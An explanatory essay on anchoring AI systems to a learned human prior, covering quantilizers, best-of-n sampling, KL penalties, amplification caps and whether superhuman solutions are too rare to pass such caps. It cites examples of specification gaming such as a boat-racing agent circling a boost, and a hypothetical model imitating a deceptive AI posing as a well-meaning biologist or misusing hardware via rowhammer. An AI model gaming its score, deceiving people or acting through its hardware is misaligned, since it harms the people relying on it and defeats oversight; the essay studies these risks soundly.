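# Rare superhuman outputs and the limits of anchoring AI to human behaviour

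## What does it mean to anchor an AI system to human behaviour?

In AI safety, anchoring means limiting how far an AI system's outputs may depart from what a model of human behaviour would produce. Developers usually improve a system by optimising a measurable score that only approximates what they want, and a system that optimises the score hard enough tends to find outputs that score well but help nobody. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a system that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners by circling over a single boost to collect points, never finishing the race. The argument for anchoring is that a system choosing only among things people commonly do would seldom cause this kind of trouble, because people seldom do.

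The main objection to anchoring is that it may make AI less useful. Developers hope that AI will produce things no person has produced, such as a proof of an open conjecture or the design of a new drug, but a model of human behaviour gives very little probability to such outputs, just as it does to unprecedented harms. An anchor tight enough to exclude the harms may therefore exclude the discoveries too. How serious this problem is depends on how far each kind of anchor lets the system depart from human behaviour.

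### The prior and its tail

Developers train a language model to predict human text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For any beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the probability of the whole:

P(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(end | y₁ … y_T)

*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all possible strings. Even a string that nobody has written has a probability, though usually a tiny one. The distribution before any selection or optimisation is called the *prior*, or base distribution. Just as a language model assigns probabilities to strings, a model trained on recordings of people at work assigns a probability to each action a person might take next.

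The *tail* consists of outputs that are very unlikely under the prior. Every exact wording of a long text is rare. If each token of a 300-token answer had a probability of one half, that exact answer would have a probability below one in 10⁹⁰, however ordinary its content. It makes more sense to ask how probable a *kind* of output is, adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that amount to the same plan or the same proof. "One in a million" below refers to kinds of output, but the arithmetic is the same as for a single string.

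A prior that a model learns from human data is only an estimate of human behaviour. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) uses neural networks as a proxy for a "human language model", which the paper acknowledges is unknown. A commenter under the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* points out that the training text includes a great deal of fiction, so a model's idea of what people would do can be rather skewed. For example, villains are more common in novels than in workplaces.

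An *anchor* is any rule that limits how far a system's outputs may depart from the prior. *Selection* means drawing many outputs from the prior and keeping those that score best or pass a check. Without an anchor, selection can move a system's outputs far from the prior. The underlying model stays the same, but high-scoring outputs become more likely to reach the user and low-scoring ones rarely do. In practice the score is a *proxy score*, which may differ from what the developer wants, and outputs that exploit the difference become more likely along with the good ones. The quantilizer, best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty each limit this shift in a different way.

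### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, set out the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization". A quantilizer ranks the prior's outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their prior probabilities:

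Q(y) = P(y) / q, if y lies in the top fraction q by score

Q(y) = 0, otherwise

An output that straddles the threshold receives the remaining probability, so that the total is 1. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the prior. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an optimiser that always returns the highest-scoring output the prior can produce.

MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, illustrates the purpose of anchoring with a system whose task is to cure cancer. One perverse way to reduce cancer rates is to increase the rate of some other terminal illness. An imperfect score could rank that plan highly. People almost never act on such plans, so a prior based on human actions gives them almost no probability, and a quantilizer is much less likely than an optimiser to choose one.

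The formula shows how much less likely. Dividing by q is the only way in which an output gains probability, so for every output

Q(y) ≤ P(y) / q.

The factor 1/q is the *amplification cap*. Now let c(y) be any hidden cost, meaning a harm that the score leaves out, and assume only that c(y) is never negative. Then

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (P(y) / q) c(y) = (1/q) × Σ P(y) c(y).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of sampling from the prior. The derivation does not use the score, so this limit holds however badly the developer specified the score. It also holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is.

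If q = 0.01, the cap is 100, so an output with a prior probability of one in a million can reach at most one in ten thousand. It reaches that figure only if it ranks in the top 1% by score; otherwise its probability falls to zero. The cap applies to good and bad outputs alike, so a brilliant proof with the same prior probability has the same limit.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score of any rule that keeps expected hidden cost within 1/q times the prior's, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. If a rule made some output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the prior, the hidden cost might fall entirely on that output, and the rule would break the limit. An acceptable rule must therefore respect the cap for every output separately. The highest score under that cap comes from filling the top-scoring outputs up to it and giving the rest no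 probability, which is what a quantilizer does. Carey adds that a rule has no limit on its possible loss if it gives any probability to an output outside the prior.

This is a worst-case result, which assumes the developer knows nothing about where the hidden cost lies. A developer who can recognise some harmful outputs can exclude them directly and do better. Another commenter under *explained simply quantilizers* observes that the case for quantilizing is strongest when a policy known to be safe is easy to specify but it is hard to say anything about the cost.

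LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* treats the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but the sampling itself is not difficult. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure that draws outputs from a model (the prior) until one reaches a score threshold. If a share w of the prior's outputs reaches the threshold, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average and makes each acceptable output 1/w times as likely as before. This is a quantilizer with q = w. Obtaining a prior that the developer has reason to trust is harder.

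Resampling until an output passes the threshold anchors the system to human behaviour only if the developer also limits the number of draws. This limit matters for safety because, without it, fixing the threshold does not fix q. If only one output in a billion passes, unlimited resampling makes that output a billion times as likely.

### Best-of-n with a fixed n

*Best-of-n* starts from the number of draws. The system draws n outputs from the prior and returns the one with the highest score. For a given output y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, Beirami and colleagues show that the probability of returning y is

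B(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

One toy model has three possible outputs, with prior probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. Under best-of-5, the worst output falls to 0.2%, the middle one stays near 59% and the best one rises to 41%, about four times its prior probability.

It could not have become more than five times as likely. The system can return y only if y appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n × P(y). Hence

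B(y) ≤ n × P(y),

which is the quantilizer's cap with n in place of 1/q. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same fact, stated as a density ratio of at most N relative to the reference policy, which is the prior under another name. The cost guarantee follows as before: for any non-negative hidden cost, best-of-100 incurs at most 100 times the prior's expected cost. An output with a prior probability of one in a million again reaches at most one in ten thousand.

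A quantilizer and best-of-n sampling distribute probability differently below the same cap. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always returns something from the top 1% of the prior. Best-of-100 does so only about 63% of the time, since all 100 draws miss the top 1% with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Best-of-n is therefore gentler at the same cap, and it is simpler to run. It remains an anchor only while n stays fixed, because the cap loosens as n grows. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that drawing more samples also worsens the problem of optimising against a flawed proxy score.

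To compare anchors as a whole, researchers use a measure of total departure from the prior, the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). It is the average log-ratio between the new distribution and the prior, where the average runs over the new distribution:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log( Q(y) / P(y) ).

Two identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the threshold does not split an output, every output that a quantilizer can return has the same ratio, 1/q, so its KL divergence is log(1/q), or about 4.6 nats for q = 0.01.

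For best-of-n the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 3.6 nats for n = 100. The expression comes from treating the winner's rank as continuous. An output that outscores a share u of the prior becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners yields the formula. Several earlier papers took the formula to be the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and that the gap can be large. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each single output is so rare that n draws almost never repeat one, as one would expect with long texts. On a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where a model has few plausible answers, it overstates the departure even at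 n of about 20.

### KL penalties and KL budgets

The KL divergence can itself serve as the anchor. A developer trains the system to maximise

expected score − β × KL(Q‖P),

where β sets the price of each nat of departure. With a KL *budget* the developer instead maximises the score subject to a fixed ceiling on the divergence. The two versions are closely related, since a higher β leads to a smaller departure and a ceiling corresponds to some value of β. The exact solution of the penalised problem is

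K(y) = P(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where r(y) is the score of y and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this formula as an update of beliefs: the model's original distribution is the prior, and the exponentiated score plays the part of evidence.

This form of anchor is closest to ordinary practice. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reports that the objective appears both in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score reflects human preferences, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where it reflects whether an answer is correct. The paper adds that many algorithms in use optimise only approximations of the objective, so the formula describes real systems only roughly. The reference point also varies. Aminian and colleagues measure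 departure from an already fine-tuned model, which may differ somewhat from the raw statistics of human text.

A KL limit constrains the average log-ratio between a system's output probabilities and the prior ones, but unlike an amplification cap, it does not cap the ratio for each output. This difference matters a great deal for rare outputs. Suppose a developer sets a KL limit of 3.6 nats, the largest divergence best-of-100 can produce. A system could use all of it on one output with a prior probability of one in a million, raising that probability to about 30% while keeping all other outputs in their original proportions. Under best-of-100, the same output's probability could not exceed one in ten thousand. Even a limit of 0.02 nats would let a system raise it to about 0.3%, an amplification of nearly three thousand.

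A small KL budget does limit averages. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that if the true reward lies between 0 and some maximum, its expected value can exceed the prior's by at most that maximum times √(KL/2). The same inequality limits the rise in any hidden harm's expected value, provided the harm has a maximum. At 0.02 nats the limit is a tenth of the maximum, which may be reassuring for minor faults but is of little use for a catastrophe. At 3.6 nats the limit exceeds the maximum, so it restricts nothing.

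With the penalty version, a developer can still get a cap by bounding the score. If every score lies between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1, and no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. Setting β to about 0.22 gives a cap of 100. This assumes that training reaches the exact solution.

*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing systems from exploiting their reward over many steps, lists several shortcomings of keeping a system close to a safe policy, including that the "distance" may be unrelated to risk and that it is hard to tune. The arithmetic above supports the first point when the distance is a KL divergence. For quantilization, the paper lists a different difficulty, judging what counts as good enough, which here means choosing q.

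### Conditions for the guarantee

The 1/q limit bounds the quantilizer only relative to the prior, so it gives no protection if the prior is already dangerous. Carey spells out the conditions by splitting true performance into an explicit score U, which the system can see, and a hidden part I, which may be a cost (negative) or a benefit (positive).

The first condition is that the demonstrations must rarely incur the hidden cost. In Carey's terms, demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the hidden part averages no worse than −k when people act. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then show it by example. The second condition is that hidden benefits must be bounded: no output may be better than its score suggests by more than some amount c. When both hold,

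expected true performance ≥ expected score − k/q − (1/q − 1) × c,

with both expectations taken under the quantilizer.

Suppose first that there are no hidden benefits (c = 0). A 0.01-quantilizer raises the expected score per action from €10 to €60, and its guaranteed performance is €60 − 100k, compared with €10 − k for plain imitation. The quantilizer's guarantee is better only if the people it learns from cause less than about 50 cents of hidden harm per action on average. If they cause more, the inequality still holds, but it guarantees less than imitation does, so the developer gains nothing from it.

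Hidden benefits matter because they can conceal costs in the average. If half of all ordinary actions carry a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000, the average is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate, with k = 0. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may select exactly the harmful half. The average hidden value of its actions is then −1,000, which matches the formula. MIRI reports that Taylor found the general problem: quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

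Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unbounded, every strategy other than exact imitation of the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly. A quantilizer with q below 1 therefore has no guaranteed minimum true performance. If benefits are unbounded but costs have a known maximum, a quantilizer has a guaranteed minimum, but Carey shows that either imitation or outright optimisation has a better one.

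The amplification cap still holds in all these cases, because it follows from the construction alone. The limit on any cost that is never negative also holds, but the guarantee about overall performance, which counts benefits and costs together, does not. Carey's guarantees also describe an ideal quantilizer. A real one works from a finite sample of demonstrations and only approximates the distribution Q, so it may fall short of them, although quantilizers beat optimisers in Carey's simulated tasks even without a guarantee. An open-ended task, in which ordinary actions can have very large consequences, good or bad, is close to the unbounded case, and the title of Taylor's paper accordingly restricts the proposal to "limited optimization".

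## Why might an anchor that blocks dangerous outputs also block the most useful ones?

Developers want superhuman systems largely for tasks that call for more than limited optimisation, and these are the tasks on which the objection to anchoring bears most heavily. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the most valuable things a superhuman system could produce are very rare under a prior that a model has learned from human data.
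2. An anchor with an amplification cap of t makes no output more than t times as likely as it was under the prior.
3. Some very harmful outputs are also rare under the prior, and the anchor protects people from these outputs only by keeping them rare.
4. The same cap applies to every output, because anchoring is for cases where the developer cannot tell harmful outputs from harmless ones in advance.
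5. Therefore a cap high enough for the system to produce the valuable outputs reliably is also high enough to let the harmful ones through, and a cap low enough to keep out the harmful outputs keeps out the valuable ones.

The conclusion also depends on valuable and harmful outputs being about equally rare. If the harmful ones are much rarer, a single cap might let the valuable ones through and still keep the harmful ones out.

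### Earlier versions of the objection

MIRI described the basic tradeoff in 2015, in the first public summary of quantilization. It wrote that agents looking for good strategies, rather than the best ones, seem less likely to come up with extraordinary strategies, and that this reduces both the benefits and the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

A year later, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described the difficulty as a condition on the prior. A random action from the top 1% of the prior must be likely to solve the task, while a random action from the whole prior must be safe. They called defining such a prior the main problem with quantilizers. If "likely" means at least half the time, solutions must make up at least 0.5% of everything the prior produces, so a system that imitated people would solve the task about once in 200 attempts.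 Few of the discoveries that developers hope for would turn up that often.

The 2022 forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* contains the plainest version of this argument. A generative model, such as a language model, produces new samples that resemble its training data. A system that returns a single sample from a model of good human behaviour is very unlikely to take over the world. It is also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry problems, because both outcomes are improbable under that model. The example supports the claim that both outcomes are rare, but not the stronger claim that they are equally rare.

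In a LessWrong discussion of quantilizers, one participant argued that a quantilizer is fine for a task such as stacking blocks, but that someone who wants an AI to cure cancer, or to supervise the training of a superhuman AI, is asking for something unlikely and so cannot also restrict the system to likely things. That argument holds for a rule that forbids everything below some fixed probability. But a quantilizer can return any output that ranks highly enough, however rare, provided it does not raise that output's probability too much.

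There is some reason to expect valuable and harmful rare outputs to appear together. Taylor and colleagues say that one of the main attractions of learning systems is their ability to find solutions their programmers would not have thought of. They add that a system that gets better at finding counter-intuitive solutions also gets better at finding exploits, which satisfy the stated goal but not the intended one. In their example, a system plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its developers might approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, and disapprove of a plan to build more and more robotic laboratories that run rapid experiments but damage the biosphere. People seldom do either on a very large scale.

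### How high the cap must be

Let u be the total prior probability of useful outputs, d the total prior probability of dangerous ones, and t the amplification cap, which is 1/q for a quantilizer and n for best-of-n. Adding up the cap over all the outputs in each group gives

probability of a useful output ≤ t × u

probability of a dangerous output ≤ t × d.

The system can be nearly certain to produce a useful output only if t × u is close to 1, so t must be at least about 1/u. With t = 1/u, the second line becomes

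probability of a dangerous output ≤ d / u.

Suppose useful outputs have a prior probability of one in a million. The cap must then be at least a million, and the remaining protection depends on how rare the dangerous outputs are.

| Useful outputs (u) | Dangerous outputs (d) | Upper limit on danger (d/u) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in a million | 1 |
| One in a million | One in a billion | One in a thousand |
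| One in a million | One in a trillion | One in a million |

When dangerous and useful outputs have the same prior probability (d = u), the limit on the chance of a dangerous output is 1, so the cap gives no protection. When dangerous outputs are a thousand times rarer than useful ones, the same cap limits that chance to one in a thousand, and when they are a million times rarer, to one in a million. The useful outputs are equally rare in all three cases, so their rarity alone doesn't determine whether the objection succeeds. Even if useful and dangerous outputs each had a prior probability of one in ten, a cap of ten would give no protection.

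These figures make best-of-n look slightly better than it is. A million draws include at least one useful output only about 63% of the time. A developer who wants a 99% chance needs about 4.6 million draws, which raises each limit on danger by a factor of 4.6. This calculation does not apply to a KL budget, because a KL budget sets no cap on single outputs.

A developer could accept a lower chance of success for a tighter cap, but the ratio between the limits on dangerous and useful outputs would stay the same. With a cap of 100, a useful output has a probability of at most one in ten thousand per run. In the middle case, where d is one in a billion, a dangerous output has a probability of at most one in ten million. Getting one useful output would take at least ten thousand runs on average. Over ten thousand runs, the limit on the expected number of dangerous outputs is one in a thousand,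 the same as before. The tighter cap spreads the risk over more runs, which helps a developer who can inspect each output before acting on it, and helps a great deal if a reliable verifier inspects them.

Whether one in a thousand is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Let V be the value of the useful output and H the harm that a dangerous one would do. At t = 1/u, the expected harm is at most (d/u) × H. Even if the useful output were certain, its value would be guaranteed to exceed the expected harm only when

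u × V > d × H.

If a drug design is worth €1 billion, u is one in a million and d is one in a billion, the limit on the probability of a dangerous output is one in a thousand. The limit on expected harm then equals the design's value if the harm is €1 trillion. For a harm of €1 million, such as a failed trial, it is only €1,000. If developers ran a thousand such projects, the limit on the expected number of dangerous outputs would reach one.

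The safety guarantee holds however large the hidden cost of an action is, although a commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* claimed that it disappears if the cost has no upper bound, and the reply expressed scepticism that useful bounds exist. Unbounded costs are still a practical problem, because a tiny probability of an enormous harm can make the prior's own expected cost large, and the guarantee then offers little protection. A developer who has watched people act safely a million times has learned very little about an event with a probability of one in a billion.

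The limit d/u is also a worst case, reached when the score ranks dangerous outputs as highly as possible. Suppose again that useful and dangerous outputs each have a prior probability of one in a million, and that no output is both. A quantilizer with q at one in a million returns only dangerous outputs if the score ranks them all at the top, and only useful ones if it ranks those at the top instead. If they all tie for the top score, it returns each kind about half the time. With these priors the cap gives no protection, so the outcome depends entirely on the quality of the score.

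The limit has a different meaning if a single output can be both useful and dangerous, such as a drug that cures the disease but has a delayed side effect nobody has tested for. Even a perfect ranking by usefulness does not remove this danger. If one in a thousand useful designs has such a defect and the score does not reflect it, a quantilizer that always returns a useful design returns a defective one on average once in a thousand times, which equals d/u.

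Changing the prior helps only if it raises the probability of useful outputs by a larger factor than that of dangerous ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a model for the plan of a good and extremely capable person. This can bring the system up to the level of the best human performance, but it also raises the odds of bad outcomes. For example, the model might play a biologist who invents a very beneficial technology that happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. The post treats this as a general problem of giving people more capability, since a real biologist of the same talent could make the same mistake.

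Taylor's paper proposes a method that might improve the ratio. According to MIRI, the method, called targeted-impact quantilization, specifies a restricted domain in which the system's impact is low, without requiring low impact overall. The aim is to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximising without a proportionate share of the costs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses confusion about how this works, because the proposal seems to end in the same sampling rule as before. Possibly the rule stays the same but fewer effects count as hidden costs, which would lower d and leave u unchanged. This would help only if the developer could specify the restricted domain correctly, which requires some of the knowledge that anchoring is supposed to make unnecessary.

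### Scores and hidden costs

Whether a real system comes near the worst case depends on how score and hidden cost vary together. One forum post illustrates this with a chart that plots every available action by its score and hidden cost.

On a favourable chart, most actions have modest scores and low costs. A smaller group has higher scores and still has low costs, and a much smaller group has the highest scores and very high costs. A quantilizer can do well here if its threshold is in the right place. On an unfavourable chart, every high-scoring action has a high cost. Any system that pursues the score then does badly, including a quantilizer, and the main problem is the score itself.

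An invented example shows how the threshold matters on a favourable chart. Suppose 99% of the prior's outputs are ordinary, scoring 10 with no hidden harm. Another 0.99% are clever, scoring 60, also with no hidden harm. The remaining 0.01% are exploits, which score 100 but have a hidden harm of 1,000, so their true value is −900.

| q | Share of exploits among the outputs returned | Average true value |
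|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.01% | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.4 |
| 0.001 | 10% | −36 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −900 |

With q = 0.5, the quantilizer is hardly better than imitation, because it still returns mostly ordinary outputs. With q = 0.01, it is nearly five times as good. Exploits are about a hundred times rarer than clever outputs, but the score ranks them first, so at q = 0.01 they make up about 1% of what the system returns, the highest share the cap permits. At q = 0.001, the exploits do more harm than the clever outputs do good, and at the smallest q the system returns only exploits.

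If ordinary outputs replaced the clever ones, the average true value would be highest at q = 1, where it would be 9.9. No choice of threshold could make up for the loss of the clever, high-scoring outputs.

The same post considers a design that picks at random among actions with scores close to the maximum. This design is less likely than an ordinary quantilizer to return mediocre actions but more likely to return only harmful ones. In the example, a rule that accepted scores within 10% of the maximum would return exploits every time.

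Discarding the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom works if the developer knows that most of the danger lies in extreme scores. In the example, a rule that discarded the top 0.01% and sampled from the rest of the top 1% would return only clever outputs, with an average true value of 60. A developer who also knows how the errors in the score are distributed can calculate the best percentile and always choose the action there, instead of sampling at random. But when very large errors are relatively common, small mistakes about that distribution can greatly change the calculated percentile. A quantilizer keeps the top of the ranking because it does not rely on this knowledge. Discarding the top also narrows the remaining distribution, which moves it further from the prior. A system that samples between the 90th and 99th percentiles has a cap of about 11, compared with 10 for a quantilizer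 that samples from the whole top 10%.

A rule that discards the highest-scoring outputs to remove exploits does not help with tasks that call for outputs more valuable than any people have produced. If the score is any good, such an output should get one of the highest scores, so the rule discards it too.

The post proposes that developers arrange tasks so that at least one safe, high-scoring action exists. To get one paperclip, a developer could give the system a score that stops rising after the first paperclip, and provide robotic arms and machinery to melt and stretch steel. People can see that a safe method exists because they could work it out themselves. Many similar methods probably exist, so a quantilizer that aims near the maximum score should do well. People can't give the same assurance about an undiscovered cure. A safe, high-scoring output may exist for that task too, but the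 evidence would have to come from something other than human ability to do the task.

### Counting the freedom in bits

Another measure of how much an anchor permits is the number of bits of choice it leaves the optimiser. One bit settles one yes-or-no question. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q uses log₂(1/q) bits of choice, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5, about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million.

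One critic of quantilizers has argued on a forum that, up to a constant number of extra bits, they are practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser that must describe its strategy in at most log₂(1/q) bits.

The first half shows that a quantilizer does at least as well as the limited optimiser. If the prior favours strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy that can be described in n bits has a prior probability of roughly 1/2ⁿ or more. A quantilizer with q no larger than that probability must therefore choose this strategy or one that scores at least as well.

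The second half shows that the limited optimiser does at least as well as a quantilizer. Suppose a computer program generates a fixed list of strategies, as if drawing them at random from the prior. The first few times 2ⁿ strategies on the list will almost certainly include one in the top 1/2ⁿ by score. The optimiser can specify that strategy using about n bits for its position on the list, plus a few more for the program.

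According to another forum comment, a quantilizer that samples from the top 25% of human actions is technically equivalent to an imitator of humans combined with a superintelligence that can send it only two bits. The imitator uses these bits as its random seed, which determines which sample it draws.

Counting bits gives the same answers as the ratio d/u. An output with a prior probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits to single out, one in a billion takes about 30 and one in a trillion about 40. An optimiser with 20 bits can reliably reach useful outputs at one in a million. If dangerous outputs are at one in a billion, it is 10 bits short of reaching them reliably, and the chance that the million strategies it can choose from include even one is about one in a thousand. When useful and dangerous outputs are equally rare, an optimiser that can pick out one can also pick out the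 other, because both take the same number of bits.

The equivalence does not fully support the critic's conclusion that quantilization is a failure, which rests on MIRI researchers having already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and found that approach unsatisfactory. Each extra bit doubles the cap, so an unknown constant of 20 bits would leave the cap uncertain by a factor of a million. The danger of a 20-bit choice also depends on the options. Choosing among a million samples of human behaviour can select only something a person might plausibly do, while choosing among computer programs might select one whose effects nobody has ever seen.

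The critic's argument works only if the prior is of the second kind or the environment is rich enough to give the same result, for example because one available strategy is to walk to a computer and type in a program. A commenter objected that quantilizers are only safe or smart relative to a particular prior. For best-of-n, however, a version of the equivalence holds with any prior, because choosing one of n draws amounts to log₂ n bits of selection.

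The equivalence also applies only to the outputs. The forum comment with the two-bit example adds that the two designs suggest different internal workings, which may differ in how likely the AI is to use rowhammer, a technique that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. A limit on output probabilities does not protect against harm that a system does through its hardware while searching for an output.

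*Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the small number of bits as a reason to doubt that quantilizers are worth using. Gaining 20 bits by sampling takes about a million draws, and each further bit doubles that number. The post argues that training bigger models for longer would probably be more competitive.

### Whether the prior is safe

One commenter under the 2022 post argued that the statistical tradeoff between safety and selection is probably not very important, and that the larger danger is that the model's training distribution was never safe. The commenter added that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that are not generative models, but should not be expected to be safer than the generative model they sample from. This defence applies where the training distribution is safe and the task does not need much selection.

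Given these two limits, most of the original objection still holds. A task whose solutions have a prior probability of one in a million needs a great deal of selection, so the defence does not cover it. The comment is more persuasive about where the danger comes from. In the calculation above, the cap multiplies d, so an error in a developer's estimate of d changes the result by the same factor. If a developer believes that dangerous outputs have a prior probability of one in a billion, a cap of a million appears to limit their probability to one in a thousand. If the true prior is one in a million, the same cap provides no protection.

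*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes one way this error could happen. Under heavy selection, a model that has learned to imitate people may begin to imitate people who are unlikely to exist, such as a biologist more capable than any now alive. Its training text also lets it imitate things that are not people, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and well-meaning human biologist, and such an output could score very highly. The prior probability of this output depends on what the model has learned from its training text, so a developer cannot infer it from how real biologists behave.

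Small-scale tests have used much milder selection. Carey trained quantilizers on between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts at each of three simulated tasks. In the task with 3,835 recordings, controlling a hopping robot, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 imitated roughly the best 38 and substantially outperformed plain imitation. In the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A one-in-a-million output would almost certainly not appear in data sets of this size. To assign it a probability, a developer has to rely on a model's generalisation from more common behaviour, and the same is true of one-in-a-million harms.

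Some dangerous actions may not be rare under a human prior. MIRI discusses how an agent designed to settle for a good result might build a maximiser to get it, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a target. A quantilizer would avoid this if delegating to a maximiser were bizarre under its prior. But programmers start optimisation programs every day, so a prior learned from their work would make launching one fairly probable. Most of these programs are harmless, and a developer would have to decide which of them count as dangerous before estimating d.

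## How rare are superhuman solutions under a model trained on human data?

The objection's first premise is that valuable superhuman outputs are very rare under the prior, so that u, the total prior probability of useful outputs, is tiny. "Improbable" can mean that an output is missing from the human record, that its exact string of words is improbable, or that all the outputs that solve the task have a small total probability. Only the third is a claim about u, and the other two are weak evidence about it. The premise can seem true by construction because the model learned its probabilities from what people have produced, and a superhuman output is something no person has produced, but this shows only that the output is missing from the human record.

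### Three senses of "improbable"

An answer can be probable under a model even if no human has written it down. Nobody has written down the sum of most pairs of thirty-digit numbers, yet a model that has learned to add gives the right answer a high probability. The same can happen with research problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a project whose contributors set problems from their own research that they had solved but never published. In its second round, expert referees graded proofs from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

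Sometimes a solution is new only in how it combines existing human knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, GPT-5.4 Pro took about 80 minutes to solve a problem that mathematicians had worked on for years. It used a technique they had overlooked from the theory of Markov chains (random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one). Formal verification was still under way at the time of the report.

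Failed attempts are better evidence for the premise. If people have failed to solve a problem for decades, an accurate model of how people work should usually fail too. But these failures only set an upper limit on the success rate. If 1,000 independent attempts all failed, the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 0.3%. It could still be one in a thousand, and a cap of a few thousand would then be high enough to allow success. Real attempts are not independent, because mathematicians learn the same methods and get stuck at the same obstacles, so the true upper limit is higher.

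Any long text is improbable as an exact string, however ordinary its content. If a 1,000-token proof averages one nat of surprisal per token (a probability of about 37% each), that exact proof has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴³⁴. Correct proofs may still have a combined probability of 1%. A model with one nat of uncertainty per token spreads its probability over roughly e¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length, so about one in a hundred of them would have to be a correct proof. A proof with 300 places where either of two wordings would do has 2³⁰⁰ correct versions, or about 10⁹⁰.

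Under best-of-100, the chance of drawing any particular one of these proofs is still negligible, but the chance of drawing at least one correct proof is about 63%. A single move in a board game has no alternative wordings whose probabilities can be added up. Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that the Go program AlphaGo estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose its most famous move.

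### How success grows with repeated sampling

Developers can estimate u for a problem by sampling a model on it many times. Researchers usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If the samples are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − u)ᵏ.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues where automatic tests check each proposed fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model for writing code, fixed 15.9% of the issues with one sample each and 56% with 250 samples each. At the time, the best single-attempt system fixed 43%. These models are long out of date, but the way the share of fixed issues grows with the number of samples is still informative.

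If each sample had the same 15.9% chance of fixing any issue, 250 samples would have fixed practically all of them, since the chance of 250 failures in a row would be below one in 10¹⁸. But 44% remained unfixed, so u varied enormously between issues. For an issue that none of the 250 samples fixed, u was probably at most about 1%, and may have been far smaller.

Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often follows an exponentiated power law,

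share solved after k samples ≈ exp(−a × k⁻ᵇ),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is a much slower improvement than one would expect from a single problem, where the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) resolves the puzzle using the Pythia language models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems, along with frontier systems' responses to 159 harmful prompts. On each mathematics problem, failure did fall exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average over problems, because a long tail of problems had extremely small success rates. One model, Llama 3 8B IT, produced no power law in the average, so the pattern depends on the model and the problems and does not follow from repeated sampling alone.

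The size of this tail determines how much a developer gains from more samples. Suppose the number of problems with a success rate near u varies as uᵇ⁻¹ when u approaches zero. A problem stays unsolved after k samples with probability (1 − u)ᵏ, and averaging this over all the problems gives an unsolved share proportional to k⁻ᵇ. The average u among the unsolved problems is about b/k, so the more samples a developer has already drawn, the rarer the remaining solutions are likely to be.

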